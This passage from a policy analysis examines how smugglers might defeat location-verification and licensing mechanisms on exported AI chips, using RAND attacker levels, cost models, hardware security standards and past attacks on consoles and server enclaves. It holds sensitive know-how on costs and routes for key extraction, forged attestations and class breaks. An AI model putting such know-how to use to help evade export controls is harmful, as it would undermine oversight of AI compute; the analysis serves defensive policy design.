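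### Legal cover is no longer a sign of a large operation

On RAND's scale, legal cover first appears at OC4, together with 100 staff and $10 million. This is reasonable for weight theft, because a small criminal group that breaks into a US company has to worry about the police, while an intelligence agency operating from its own country mostly doesn't.

A host government that wants the chips can give the same protection to anyone, for example by declining to investigate. A five-person workshop could then advertise for chip engineers, buy microscopes under its own name and take as long as it liked, all on a budget far below OC4's. RAND's scale is cumulative, so it has no level for a group that has this one advantage of a state operation but lacks the people, equipment and expertise.

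IAPS's three adversary classes have a similar problem, because they treat only attackers who will spend a great deal as indifferent to discovery. A protected workshop has little money but no particular reason to hide, while a multinational company can have a great deal of money and still strongly want to avoid scandal.

The host government may also help more actively. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attacks on response times become easier if an internet service provider cooperates with the adversary. RAND reserves comparable help, intercepting communications, for OC4 and above.

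This protection covers the workshop and perhaps the data centre, but the reseller in a third country who signed the purchase order is still exposed to local law and US penalties. It also doesn't provide the expertise needed to open a chip. Burga thinks that forging locations at scale may be feasible only for openly adversarial, state-backed actors with physical access, which suggests that expertise would still be the scarce resource.

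### What happens when a chip stops answering

A diverter may prefer to ignore the check instead of trying to beat it. He can disconnect his chip from the public internet and keep computing, whereas a thief has to act to obtain weights. Burga concedes that taking chips offline is comparatively easy, but argues that it would raise suspicion, because a chip that stops responding no longer confirms its location, and BIS could concentrate on those chips.

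How much skill a diverter needs therefore depends on the consequences of silence. The grades in the last column below are rough judgements with no equivalent in RAND's report.

| Result of silence | Least the diverter has to do | Technical capacity required |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Disconnect the chip from the check | Almost none |
| BIS investigates the buyer | Buy through a company he can abandon | Almost none |
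| An inspector visits | Keep the chips answering, or deceive the inspector | Varies with the check and the inspector |
| The supplier refuses further orders | Keep answering until he has all the chips he wants | Varies with the check |
| The chip slows down or stops | Forge answers or licences, or disable the lock, on every chip | Potentially very high |

By the time of an investigation, there may be nobody left to punish. According to Burga, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. If the company existed only to place one order, its owner loses little when BIS blacklists it, whereas a distributor that has been in business for twenty years would lose much more. Staying silent can therefore be a good option for the shell company but a terrible one for the distributor, even if neither employs any engineers.

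Regulators can strengthen the response without touching the chip, for example by reading any unclear result in the least favourable way. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a slow reply can't rule out a restricted location, the regulator could assume the chip is there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a precedent from nuclear non-proliferation, where refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation. This presumption works best against a party with something to lose, such as a government that wants to stay in an agreement, but a dissolved shell company can ignore it.

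Another option is Avellar's proposal to use delay-based checks as a first line of detection, then inspect by video or on site when something looks wrong. A lack of resources could undermine this, because BIS can't chase every silent chip. Rehman also objects that the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, which needn't be unannounced. A company that knows when the auditor is coming can move incriminating items off site first. Almost any company could do this, since it takes only a lorry and some notice.

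The strongest response to a chip whose location can't be verified is to disable it. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work in only one part of the world. A milder response would restrict the chip's connections to other chips until its owner explained the lapse. But the Chip Security Act, as quoted by CAIS Action Fund, has a clause against mandatory kill switches. Unless manufacturers add one voluntarily, a chip that stops verifying its location would trigger only a report and perhaps an investigation. A diverter who needs just one shipment, and doesn't care if the buyer named on the invoice is investigated, therefore needs almost no technical capacity.

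Making the response harsher is risky because chips also go silent when they develop faults, when networks fail, or when some data centres deliberately cut themselves off from the internet. RAND recommends a completely isolated network for storing weights at SL5, and O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between isolation and location checks as an open problem. Shutting down silent chips automatically could disable the hardware of some of the most security-conscious customers as well as that of smugglers.

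### Where the original levels still apply

A location check also depends on organisations that the diverter doesn't own. The manufacturer holds the private keys for signing firmware, and a licence provider would hold the key for signing licences. Somebody has to run the landmark servers. There may also be a central registry of each chip's buyer and permitted location. RAND's assumptions apply again to an attacker who targets any of these, because he starts outside, somebody is watching, and a single success may be enough.

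RAND's OC levels apply here with little change. Bribing an employee to misuse a signing key is much the same crime as bribing one to copy weights, which RAND's experts considered quite feasible for attackers at OC3 and above. Rohlf thinks defenders should expect states to target the source code of these mechanisms and the computers of the engineers who write it. The OC3 insider also fits well, since the manufacturer's own staff could do great damage with very little money.

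The security levels need more adjustment than the attacker levels. A signing key is a small secret that a company can keep offline and use rarely, so it can have some of the strictest protections in SL4 and SL5. Limits on outgoing data won't help, but isolation, guards and approval by several people should. Landmark servers are much harder to protect, because they have to be online to work. R Street Institute, citing CSET's analysis, gives a range of 39 to 500 servers for a worldwide network. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

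A regulator can use many landmarks and can tolerate some of them being compromised. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that still gives reliable locations when an attacker controls some of the landmarks, and they recommend repeating the measurements many times. With both in place, an attacker would have to compromise a sizeable share of the network and keep control of it. Flooding the servers with traffic is easier, but it only produces missing responses, so its effect again depends on how the regulator treats those.

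R Street Institute also argues that location checks would defeat the purpose of the chip's trusted execution environment by adding a network path to it. This conclusion seems too strong. Avellar and Burga both describe the checks as using functions that advanced chips already have, and a chip can sign a random number without revealing anything about the data it is processing. New code in such a sensitive place is still a real risk to honest customers, and that risk depends on how well the manufacturer writes the code and who can sign updates to it.

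IAPS expects that combining the registry with location checks would make large-scale forgery impractical for most non-state attackers. One reason may be that the registry ties each key to one chip, so a diverter can't use a single extracted key to authenticate a whole warehouse of chips. But someone who could edit the registry could remove the protection for thousands of chips at once. A diverter will look for the easiest way in, so a well-protected chip is of limited use if its manufacturer stores the signing key on an ordinary office network.

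### When an attack pays for itself

The cost of attacking a chip has two parts. The one-off cost, F, pays for developing the method. The per-chip cost, c, pays for applying it to each further chip. If a diverter has N chips and defeating the check is worth V to him for each one, then, leaving aside any penalties, the attack pays when

F/N + c < V

Burga's figures give an illustrative value for V. He put 1,700 chips of the Nvidia H100 class at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Anyone who buys even one chip at that price exceeds the budgets for RAND's two lowest grades, which are $1,000 for OC1 and $10,000 for OC2.

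Not every owner of expensive chips is an OC3 attacker. A reseller may hold $42.5 million of chips and employ nobody who could take one apart. His wealth is in his stock, most of which he hopes to sell. RAND's budgets are meant for the operation itself, and he could still spend only $5,000 on defeating the check. The value of a shipment is therefore a poor guide to the skill of the person behind it.

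The table treats RAND's three highest budget ceilings as one-off costs and leaves out the per-chip cost. The smaller number of chips is close to the number in a case AI Frontiers reported, in which more than 8,000 chips went to Russia through an Indian company. The larger is an estimate, relayed by Tavenner, of how many advanced AI chips smugglers brought into China in total in 2024 and 2025.

| One-off cost | Cost per chip over 8,000 chips | Cost per chip over 450,000 chips | Chips needed to break even at $25,000 each |
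|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (OC3 ceiling) | $125 | about $2 | 40 |
| $10 million (OC4 ceiling) | $1,250 | about $22 | 400 |
| $1 billion (OC5 ceiling) | $125,000 | about $2,200 | 40,000 |

For someone with 8,000 chips, a $10 million attack is a bargain because it costs a twentieth of what the chips are worth. A $1 billion attack on the same shipment costs five times as much as the chips, so a government would do better to spend the money on another 40,000 chips, if it could find a seller. The $1 billion attack starts to make sense only when the attacker can spread its cost over a large part of the trade in diverted chips.

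As far as anyone knows, no single smuggler handles 450,000 chips. The chips in that estimate presumably passed through many hands and included several models, each of which might need a different attack. The $2,200 figure therefore applies to a state that develops a method for everyone in its territory, or to a seller who supplies most of the market, and only if the method works on most of those models.

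The budget ceilings also aren't estimates of what it costs to break an AI chip. If the real one-off cost were $200,000, eight chips would be enough to break even, and many small diverters would have a reason to try.

These results depend heavily on the per-chip cost, c. If c is $20,000, only $5,000 of each chip's value remains to pay for development, so the $10 million attack needs 2,000 chips to break even instead of 400, and the $1 billion attack needs 200,000. If c is $25,000 or more, the attack never pays, however many chips the diverter has. Ruined chips also reduce the return. If an attack destroys one chip in five, the average value per chip attempted falls from $25,000 to $20,000.

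Penalties raise the diverter's costs in the same way. Suppose a distributor with 400 chips believes he has a 5% chance of losing a business worth $10 million. His expected loss is $500,000, or $1,250 a chip. A shell company with no money in the bank has an expected loss close to zero. The same technical attack can therefore be profitable for the shell company but not for the distributor.

V is the hardest quantity to estimate. It equals the chip's market price if the chip is useless until the diverter defeats the mechanism. If a chip's failure to respond only triggers an investigation, he can use the chip anyway, and defeating the check is worth only the trouble it saves him. V also falls when he can get similar chips without the mechanism. Rohlf objects to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power he needs. An expensive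 attack makes little sense while he can buy plenty of older, unprotected chips at a small premium. For a government that can't get chips any other way, V could be well above $25,000, because military planners may be willing to pay more than the market price.

### Class breaks and tools for sale

A class break is an attack that, once developed, works cheaply on every device of the same design, so c in the formula is close to zero. Rohlf gives an example of each extreme. If every chip has the same memory error in its security software, an attacker can use one exploit on all of them. If each chip instead derives a unique key from tiny differences in its circuits, the attacker may have to extract every key separately with custom equipment. Rohlf concludes that, even in the attacker's best case, the cost of an attack should grow in proportion to the number of devices.

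Suppose that either attack costs $1 million to develop and the diverter has 8,000 chips, so development comes to $125 a chip. Using the shared software flaw might add $10 a chip, for a total of $135. If he instead has to spend $30,000 extracting a key from each chip, the total is $30,125 a chip, and he is better off leaving the chips alone. RAND would place a $1 million operation at OC3 in both cases, so the difference in cost comes from the chip's design rather than the attacker's level.

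Some proposals aim to raise the attacker's cost per chip. Burga's draft rule would give chips a high-security certificate only if their protections are costly to circumvent, "for example by requiring significant time or cost proportional to the number of items". The scattered blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* serve the same purpose. If removing them took 2,000 edits at $15 each, the attacker would pay $30,000 per chip. But only attackers who modify the hardware would face this cost. An attacker with a stolen licence-signing key could produce valid permits for all the chips at almost no cost, and the blocks would accept them. A flaw in the logic that all the blocks share could have much the same effect.

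Burga is fairly optimistic that forging locations would be hard at scale. He expects it may require extracting a private key from each GPU and sending precisely timed replies for thousands of them. If he is right, c is substantial. But his argument assumes that no common flaw exists, and nobody can establish that just from how much work the intended route takes.

Class breaks also separate the person who develops an attack from the person who uses it. A laboratory could spend $10 million on a method and sell it to 50 customers for $300,000 each, bringing in $15 million. A customer with 100 chips would pay $3,000 per chip, far less than each chip is worth, and would need only enough skill to follow the instructions. On RAND's scale, the laboratory's budget would be at the upper limit for OC4. The customer might have the expertise of an OC1 amateur but get the results of an OC4 operation.

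Ordinary hacking already works this way. RAND points to ready-made toolkits such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which let people with extremely limited expertise test systems for a wide range of known flaws. Old flaws remain useful for years if nobody fixes them. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Their victims had neglected to update, whereas a diverter with a working exploit would deliberately avoid updating.

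Selling a tool does carry a risk for the seller. RAND notes that each use of a widely applicable flaw may expose it, and a state that wants to keep its method secret may not share it at all. The more customers there are, the sooner one of them talks or lets a modified chip reach the manufacturer. Exposure matters more if the chips need regular licences, because the manufacturer can require a repair before issuing the next one. An exploit that hasn't already removed the licence check may then stop working within weeks. If the chips can run without ever contacting anyone, the manufacturer can repair only the ones it hasn't sold yet.

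## How do hardware-security standards grade an attacker who holds the device?

Like chip exporters, makers of bank cards and pay-TV decoders have customers who can attack the device in private. Since the early 1990s, security engineers have developed several scales for grading these attackers or the devices that must resist them. The scales cover some of what RAND's levels leave out, though nobody designed them for chip diversion.

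### IBM's three classes of attacker

In 1991 IBM launched the 4753, a device that protects banks' cryptographic keys, and proposed three classes of attacker along with it. Ross Anderson quotes them in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*:

- Clever outsiders (class 1) are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. Their equipment is only moderately sophisticated, and they tend to exploit an existing weakness.
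- Knowledgeable insiders (class 2) have specialised training and experience. They can potentially get at most of the system and often have highly sophisticated tools.
- Funded organisations (class 3) can assemble teams with complementary skills, design new attacks and use the most advanced tools. They may recruit class 2 attackers.

Designers used IBM's classes to decide which attackers a device should resist. A typical microcontroller was meant to stop clever outsiders, IBM's early 4753 to stop knowledgeable insiders, and its later 4758 to stop funded organisations.

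IBM's insider, unlike RAND's, has a great deal of expertise as well as access. Diverters all have access, so IBM's distinction is more useful for grading them.

Anderson calls the classification "a bit dated", because class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment and class 3 has grown to include commercial competitors and university teams. Anyone can rent a focused ion beam, the tool that cuts and rebuilds a chip's wiring, for about $100 an hour. Forty hours would cost $4,000, which is within RAND's OC2 budget. Knowing where to cut takes skilled reverse engineers, whom Anderson considers the scarce resource, but they can also be hired. By the late 1990s some pay-TV pirates were paying commercial laboratories that usually analysed chips for their makers' competitors. A reseller with no engineers could do the same and have the abilities of a funded organisation for as long as he kept paying.

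### FIPS 140-3 grades the device

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, grades devices instead of attackers. A cryptographic module is a device, or part of one, that stores and uses cryptographic keys. The first version of the standard dates from 1994. The current one, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes most of its content from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) gives that date as the deadline for vendors to use certificates under the previous version to support new federal purchases.

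NIST describes the standard's four levels as "increasing" and "qualitative". The middle column below combines summaries from the chipmaker AMD (*Physical Security*, 2024) and the security company atsec (2019). The last column applies each level to a chip that a diverter owns.

| Level | Required physical protection | Effect in a diverter's workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No deliberate obstacle |
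| 2 | An opaque covering and tamper evidence | Little, unless an inspector looks at the chip later |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door, and resists probing through its openings | Stops someone who opens the lid, but perhaps not someone who cuts through a wall |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure, with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults | Designed to resist physical attack from any direction |

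These levels are unevenly spaced. Anderson writes that IBM engineers originally proposed six, and the government adopted the lowest three and the highest. This left a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. Many of the better commercial products fell in this gap. They were designed to keep out clever outsiders while making an attack hard for knowledgeable insiders and expensive for funded organisations. A regulator who asked only for level 3 in AI chips might therefore get much less protection than expected.

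The right level depends on where the device will be. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired, explains that the original levels had to suit environments ranging from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". Level 1 is appropriate where guards and procedures outside the module provide the security. A diverter's workshop gives the device almost no outside protection, so level 4 is the natural choice for a device key that must withstand a skilled owner.

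Level 4 would be awkward for a whole AI chip. The IBM 4758, which held a level 4 certificate, had a metal shield inside a sensing membrane, all embedded in a solid block of plastic. An AI chip would be hard to cool inside such a block, so the block would probably have to enclose a small separate module instead.

The alarm also needs electricity. Anderson says an attacker with a focused ion beam can easily get through a chip's protective mesh while the power is off. A battery solves this, but every honest customer then has to keep it charged. A temperature alarm that reacts to freezing may also erase a module's keys in transit, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C. Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. An AI chip that lost its device key this way would look like a smuggled one.

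None of the four levels specifies how much money, time or skill an attack should take. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) warns that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure". For example, Anderson and his students never found a way to break the 4758's hardware protections, but he and a colleague found that a banking program running on it would leak keys if sent the right sequence of commands.

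### Common Criteria points for finding and repeating an attack

The Common Criteria are an international framework for testing product security. Their method for smartcards measures the effort an attack requires, called its attack potential, and counts the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the detailed rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2. ENISA's page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* lists the final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

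An evaluator scores an attack in three steps:

1. He scores identification, the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. This phase produces a script with step-by-step instructions.
2. He scores exploitation, the effort a different attacker would need to follow the script on another device of the same type. He often estimates this without carrying it out.
3. He adds the two scores.

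These are the points for each factor, with identification before the slash and exploitation after it:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
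| Devices needed | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings. An attacker counts as an expert if they can devise new attacks, implement newly published ones or operate a very complex tool. Restricted knowledge is what the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, while sensitive and critical knowledge stays with progressively smaller teams. Equipment is standard if its purchase price is up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. An evaluator may reconsider the bespoke grade if attackers can rent the tool.

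Special test samples are devices on which the attacker can run any software, switch off protections or choose the secret key. The attacker can practise on them, and some attacks are impossible without them.

The total determines which attackers the device can resist. Below 16 points it gets no rating, and each higher rating has a minimum:

| Attack potential the device resists | Minimum total |
|---|---|
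| High | 31 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21 |
| Basic | 16 |

If any factor is "not practical", the attack counts as useless and the rating is automatically high. What is practical depends on the situation. ENISA gives the example of a card whose issuer deactivates its keys within days of a reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week useless. But if the card contains a key that works across the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. An attack can also be impractical because it needs too many devices. For a product with 20,000 units, the limit is about 1,025 units to find the attack or 248 to repeat it.

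Time spent repeating an attack adds more to the score than time spent discovering it. A month or more of discovery in the laboratory adds five points, but if every later attacker needs that long to repeat the attack, that adds eight. Exploitation generally scores zero if the laboratory extracts a master key that all the devices share. The method correctly treats this, known as a class break, as a serious weakness.

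### Scoring an attack on an AI chip

Suppose a laboratory discovers how to disturb an AI chip as it starts up, so that the chip accepts altered firmware and gives false responses to location checks. Specialists in several fields spend three months finding the method and ruin 20 chips. Afterwards, a technician can repeat the attack in half a day per chip with cheap equipment. The attack is hypothetical, but the points follow ENISA's rules.

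| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | 5 | Half a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 7 | Proficient technician | 2 |
| Knowledge | Documents under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Already in the script | 0 |
| Chips needed | 20 | 1 | One | 0 |
| Equipment | Over €200,000 | 5 | Under €10,000 | 2 |
| Special samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
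| Total | | 20 | | 7 |

The attack scores 27. If nobody finds an easier one, the chip resists attackers of moderate potential, which is one band below the top.

The OC level depends on whether one grades the laboratory's work or the technician's. If the laboratory employs four specialists at $200,000 a year each, their three months of work cost $200,000. The ruined chips, at $25,000 each, add $500,000, and the equipment might add $250,000. The total is $950,000, just under RAND's $1 million ceiling for OC3, and the team and the timescale fit OC3 too. The example assumes success, so it doesn't count against the low odds that RAND's experts gave such a group. The technician needs only the tools and skills of an OC2 attacker, or perhaps less.

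The number of chips also affects the level. If a diverter has 8,000 chips and each takes half a day, the work takes 32,000 hours, or 16 technicians for a year. At $50 an hour, the labor costs $1.6 million, more than the research. The whole operation then costs about $2.55 million, which exceeds the OC3 budget even though the people involved are no more capable.

A very different attack can have the same Common Criteria score. Suppose an expert finds a way to extract the device key by editing the chip's circuits, using public information, fewer than ten chips and a bespoke machine. Finding the method takes under a month and scores 13 (3 for time, 5 for expertise and 5 for equipment). Each further chip still needs an expert and the machine for four days, so repeating the attack scores 14 (4 for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment), which again brings the total to 27.

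| | Start-up attack | Circuit editing |
|---|---|---|
| Points for finding and repeating | 20 + 7 | 13 + 14 |
| Rough cost of each further chip | $200 | $7,200 |
| Labour for 8,000 chips | 16 technician-years | 128 expert-years |

The $7,200 assumes four eight-hour days of machine time at Anderson's $100 an hour and an expert at $1,000 a day. Editing the tiny circuits of a modern AI chip could cost much more. The cost is still well below the chip's price, so on paper the diverter could make money. A shortage of experts would probably stop him before the cost did. A regulator who saw only the total of 27 would miss this difference, so a scale for diversion should keep the two scores separate.

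If the laboratory's three months of work instead produced a master key shared by every chip, the score would be 20 for finding the attack and zero for repeating it. The chip's rating would fall two bands, from moderate to basic.

ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack shares the full script, but notes that this may be wrong when rival criminal organisations are after profit. The assumption may be just as wrong for diverters, who can sell a method or keep it to themselves.

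### The US defence levels of assurance

The US Department of Defense has its own scale for grading attacks on chips. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a National Security Agency (NSA) report, defines three levels of assurance (LoA) for custom and programmable chips in military systems. A programme chooses a level based on how much the system's failure would harm the country. The level determines which attacks the programme must guard against, based on their cost and usefulness to the attacker.

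| Level | Access the attacker needs | Technology | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | One available point, such as an internet-connected network | Publicly available | About six person-years or less |
| LoA2 | One difficult point, such as an isolated network, or several available ones | Not yet available, but with little risk of failure | At most 50 person-years |
| LoA3 | Several difficult points | Feasible to develop | A national priority that draws on many organisations |

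Measuring labour in person-years helps fill a gap in RAND's scale. A typical OC3 operation, with ten people working for six months, uses five person-years and stays within LoA1. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, which is twice the limit for LoA2. A workshop with 30 engineers would fall between OC3 and OC4 but clearly within LoA2, at least on labour. Chip diverters with government protection might well be about that size.

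NSA describes six person-years as "minimal" in LoA1 because it measures resources relative to a nation state. For a smuggler, six person-years would be a large investment, roughly $1.2 million at the salaries assumed above.

An attack's usefulness depends on the value of its effect and on how precisely the attacker can control the target and timing. The effect is most valuable if the attack disables or subverts a system and least valuable if it only degrades performance. Cheap, highly useful attacks belong to LoA1, so even the least critical systems on the scale must guard against them. Attacks that are expensive or have little use are included only at LoA3. This scale is closer to how a diverter reasons than one based on effort alone, but it measures military advantage instead of money.

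The scale also addresses a different threat, in which attackers tamper with a chip before the military receives it, for example by hiding a malicious circuit in the design. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a companion guide for programmable chips, covers only "adversary influence during the manufacturing process". The defence department wants to protect a chip's owner from people in the supply chain. Because export control has to protect a mechanism from the owner, the access column is of little use for a chip that a diverter already holds, though it suits attacks on the manufacturer's signing keys or the chip registry.

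Attackers in the supply chain may also work together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the threat from such groups from 0 to 10. In its example of a malicious circuit, a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer is the more dangerous partner. The scores rank the groups but do not measure how much worse one is than another.

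The same approach could help with diversion, where a reseller, a data-centre operator and a laboratory can each supply what the others lack. Rekhi and colleagues also list provisioning, the loading of secret keys into finished chips, as a separate step in the supply chain. A diverter with an accomplice at that step might get device keys without opening a chip.

### From a bank card to a data-centre chip

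Smartcard chips measure at most about 25 square millimetres and do a few simple jobs. ENISA expects a thorough evaluation of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months of testing. A large AI chip has far more circuits and interfaces to examine, so exporters may prefer to certify only a small security chip that holds the device key and sits beside the AI chip on the circuit board.

That certificate would show how hard it is to extract the key, but not whether the security chip is still next to the AI chip. A diverter could leave the security chip behind to answer location checks and move only the AI chip. To prevent this, the AI chip would have to be unable to work without the security chip.

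*SoK*, a survey of circuit-board attacks by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, describes how two chips can use secret keys to authenticate each other and encrypt the connection between them. This forces the attacker to break into a chip instead of tampering with the board, where the features are a hundred to a million times larger. But the AI chip then needs a well-protected secret too, and the security chip's certificate does not cover that secret.

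Putting the security circuits inside the AI chip avoids the separation problem, but the evaluator must then consider how the rest of the chip might help an attacker. A certificate for the circuits alone also may not cover the finished product. AMD says its chips' built-in functions make many of the FIPS requirements easy to meet, but it leaves coatings and enclosures to the equipment maker.

The Common Criteria points would also need new thresholds. An attack that requires nine devices scores zero for devices, which makes sense for bank cards but not for AI chips worth $225,000. However, a diverter who already owns thousands of chips can more easily spare nine than an outsider can buy them. Attackers may also have cheap devices to practice on. ENISA tells evaluators to consider "sibling products", which share features with the target but have fewer protections. An older AI chip or a gaming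 card from the same manufacturer might qualify.

### Profit, volume and years of possession

Designers often don't plan for attacks on the inside of a chip because they don't expect anyone to profit from them. Harrison and colleagues cite Microsoft's Xbox One console, whose designers worried about every exposed pin on the circuit board but not about tampering inside the chips, which would cost an attacker more than several video games. An AI chip costs as much as hundreds of games, and one successful method may work on thousands of chips, so the same reasoning could lead a designer to plan for attacks inside the chip.

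IBM's classes, FIPS 140-3 and the Common Criteria don't measure this profit or the number of chips the attacker wants to unlock. The Common Criteria count the devices an attack uses up, then score the effort of repeating it on one more device. A diverter with five chips therefore gets the same score as one with 8,000 if both use the same method.

The larger diverter also needs workbenches, spare parts and technicians, and has to take servers out of use while they are worked on. He may need a new method for each model of chip he buys. These problems could easily determine whether an attack is worthwhile, but none of the hardware scales includes them.

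Another difficulty is that a diverter may have years to attack a chip, while the evaluator is unlikely to have spent more than three months attacking it. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit for a practical attack, because card issuers normally replace their cards within that period, and a diverter may want to use an AI chip for just as long. Attack techniques also improve during that time. Once the certification bodies decide that a technique is established, evaluators stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing it, so a chip that scores 31 when it goes on sale may score less a few years later.

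Some secrets become easier to recover the longer a device stores them. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for years, until they left a lasting imprint in its memory. When the module was switched on, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

The smartcard industry can tolerate some of this because cards are cheap. When someone breaks one, the issuer can send customers a new design fairly quickly. A chip exporter can't replace chips already running in a smuggler's data centre.

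## What has it cost, and how long has it taken, to break devices in their owners' hands?

The cheapest measured attack on a protected server needed $10 of equipment. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that the hardware of the IBM 4758, by contrast, withstood Ross Anderson's team from 2000 to 2005. Both sets of attackers had physical access to the device, and neither had a state's resources. The main difference seems to be whether the manufacturer had designed the device to resist its owner.

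### Game consoles

Game consoles have a long public record of attacks by their owners. Millions of people have one at home, and some want to run pirated games or their own software.

Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in November 2001, and its protection lasted about six months. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, considered opening the chip that held the console's secret key, but rejected this as difficult, expensive and slow. Commercial equipment for a less invasive approach cost more than $25,000, so he built his own from a $33 circuit board and a programmable chip he already had. A suitable alternative to that chip would have cost about $50. Huang concluded that cheap prototyping had put such attacks within reach of "even poor students".

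Every console contained the same key, so Huang's attack was a class break, and nobody had to extract the key again. His parts fit an OC1 budget, but few amateurs could have built the device. Huang's work is probably closest to OC2, and that of the people who used the result to OC1.

Microsoft took a different approach with the Xbox One, launched in 2013. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explains that his team designed the console on the assumption that nothing read from its storage or even its memory could be trusted. He said hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but had not managed this with the Xbox One in close to six years.

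Microsoft used the price of several games as its benchmark for tampering inside a chip, or $600 for ten games at an illustrative $60 each. This limit applies to one owner attacking one console, so in the formula F/N + c < V, Microsoft was trying to keep the per-chip cost c above the value V. The limit doesn't account for the one-off cost F, which a single enthusiast can pay on behalf of everyone else.

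In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that defeats the Xbox One's deepest protection by glitching the chip's power supply. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that he had to develop new tools to observe the console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that his experiments involved between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Even with good settings, only about one attempt in 10,000 works.

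If each attempt took one second, the two million attempts to find the settings would take 23 days. Each success after that would take just under three hours on average. Few gamers would wait that long every time they switched on the console, but the owner of an AI chip might not mind, because a data centre can run a chip for weeks between restarts.

The break doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft misjudged the cost of tampering inside a chip. Harrison and colleagues count glitching as an attack on the circuit board, because it manipulates signals entering the chip from outside. But a commenter in crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* writes that somebody first had to read the console's start-up code from the chip with an electron microscope. If that is right, at least one person did pay for work inside a chip, and others could then use the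 findings.

The claim that the design lasted 12 years is also debatable. Another commenter in the thread had helped write an earlier software exploit, though he doesn't consider it a proper hack because it never reached the main operating system. Others had already extracted decrypted games. Hackers may also have had less reason to try, because Microsoft has let people install their own software through a developer mode since 2016. Kotaku relays a suggestion that this "likely killed the motivation" to attack the console. Diverted AI chips are worth far more than a console, so the same protection might not have lasted as long on them.

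Even so, the Xbox One is evidence that a mass-market product can resist attacks by its owners for years. It cost $499 at launch, according to the forum thread, so the protection can't have been very expensive per console. Bliss affects only early hardware, and an update can't fix those consoles because the flaw is in the silicon.

### Server processors and AI accelerators

Attacks on servers are more directly relevant to AI chips, and many have been much cheaper. They target the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the processor. The processor uses a secret key to sign an attestation, a statement about what it is running, so that a remote customer can check that the area is intact. An attacker who extracts the key can sign false attestations.

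Researchers published several physical attacks on these features in 2024 and 2025. BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, used $10 of equipment against AMD processors, according to SecurityWeek. In 2025 a team that included KU Leuven published Battering RAM, which used a module costing less than €50 and worked on Intel and AMD servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware.

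Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to the newer DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), again spending less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment. They argue that hobbyists could build the hardware with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

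The price doesn't include the researchers' time. Six people worked on TEE.fail, and they had to study the processor and modify its operating system as well as build the hardware. If each spent half their time on it for six months, the work would take 1.5 person-years, or $300,000 at a salary of $200,000 a year. This would put the development at OC3, even though the equipment is within an OC1 budget.

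Repeating the attack takes much less time. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, puts it at three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so a diverter with 8,000 chips might have 1,000 servers. At 15 minutes each, one technician would need 250 hours, or about six working weeks, to attack them all.

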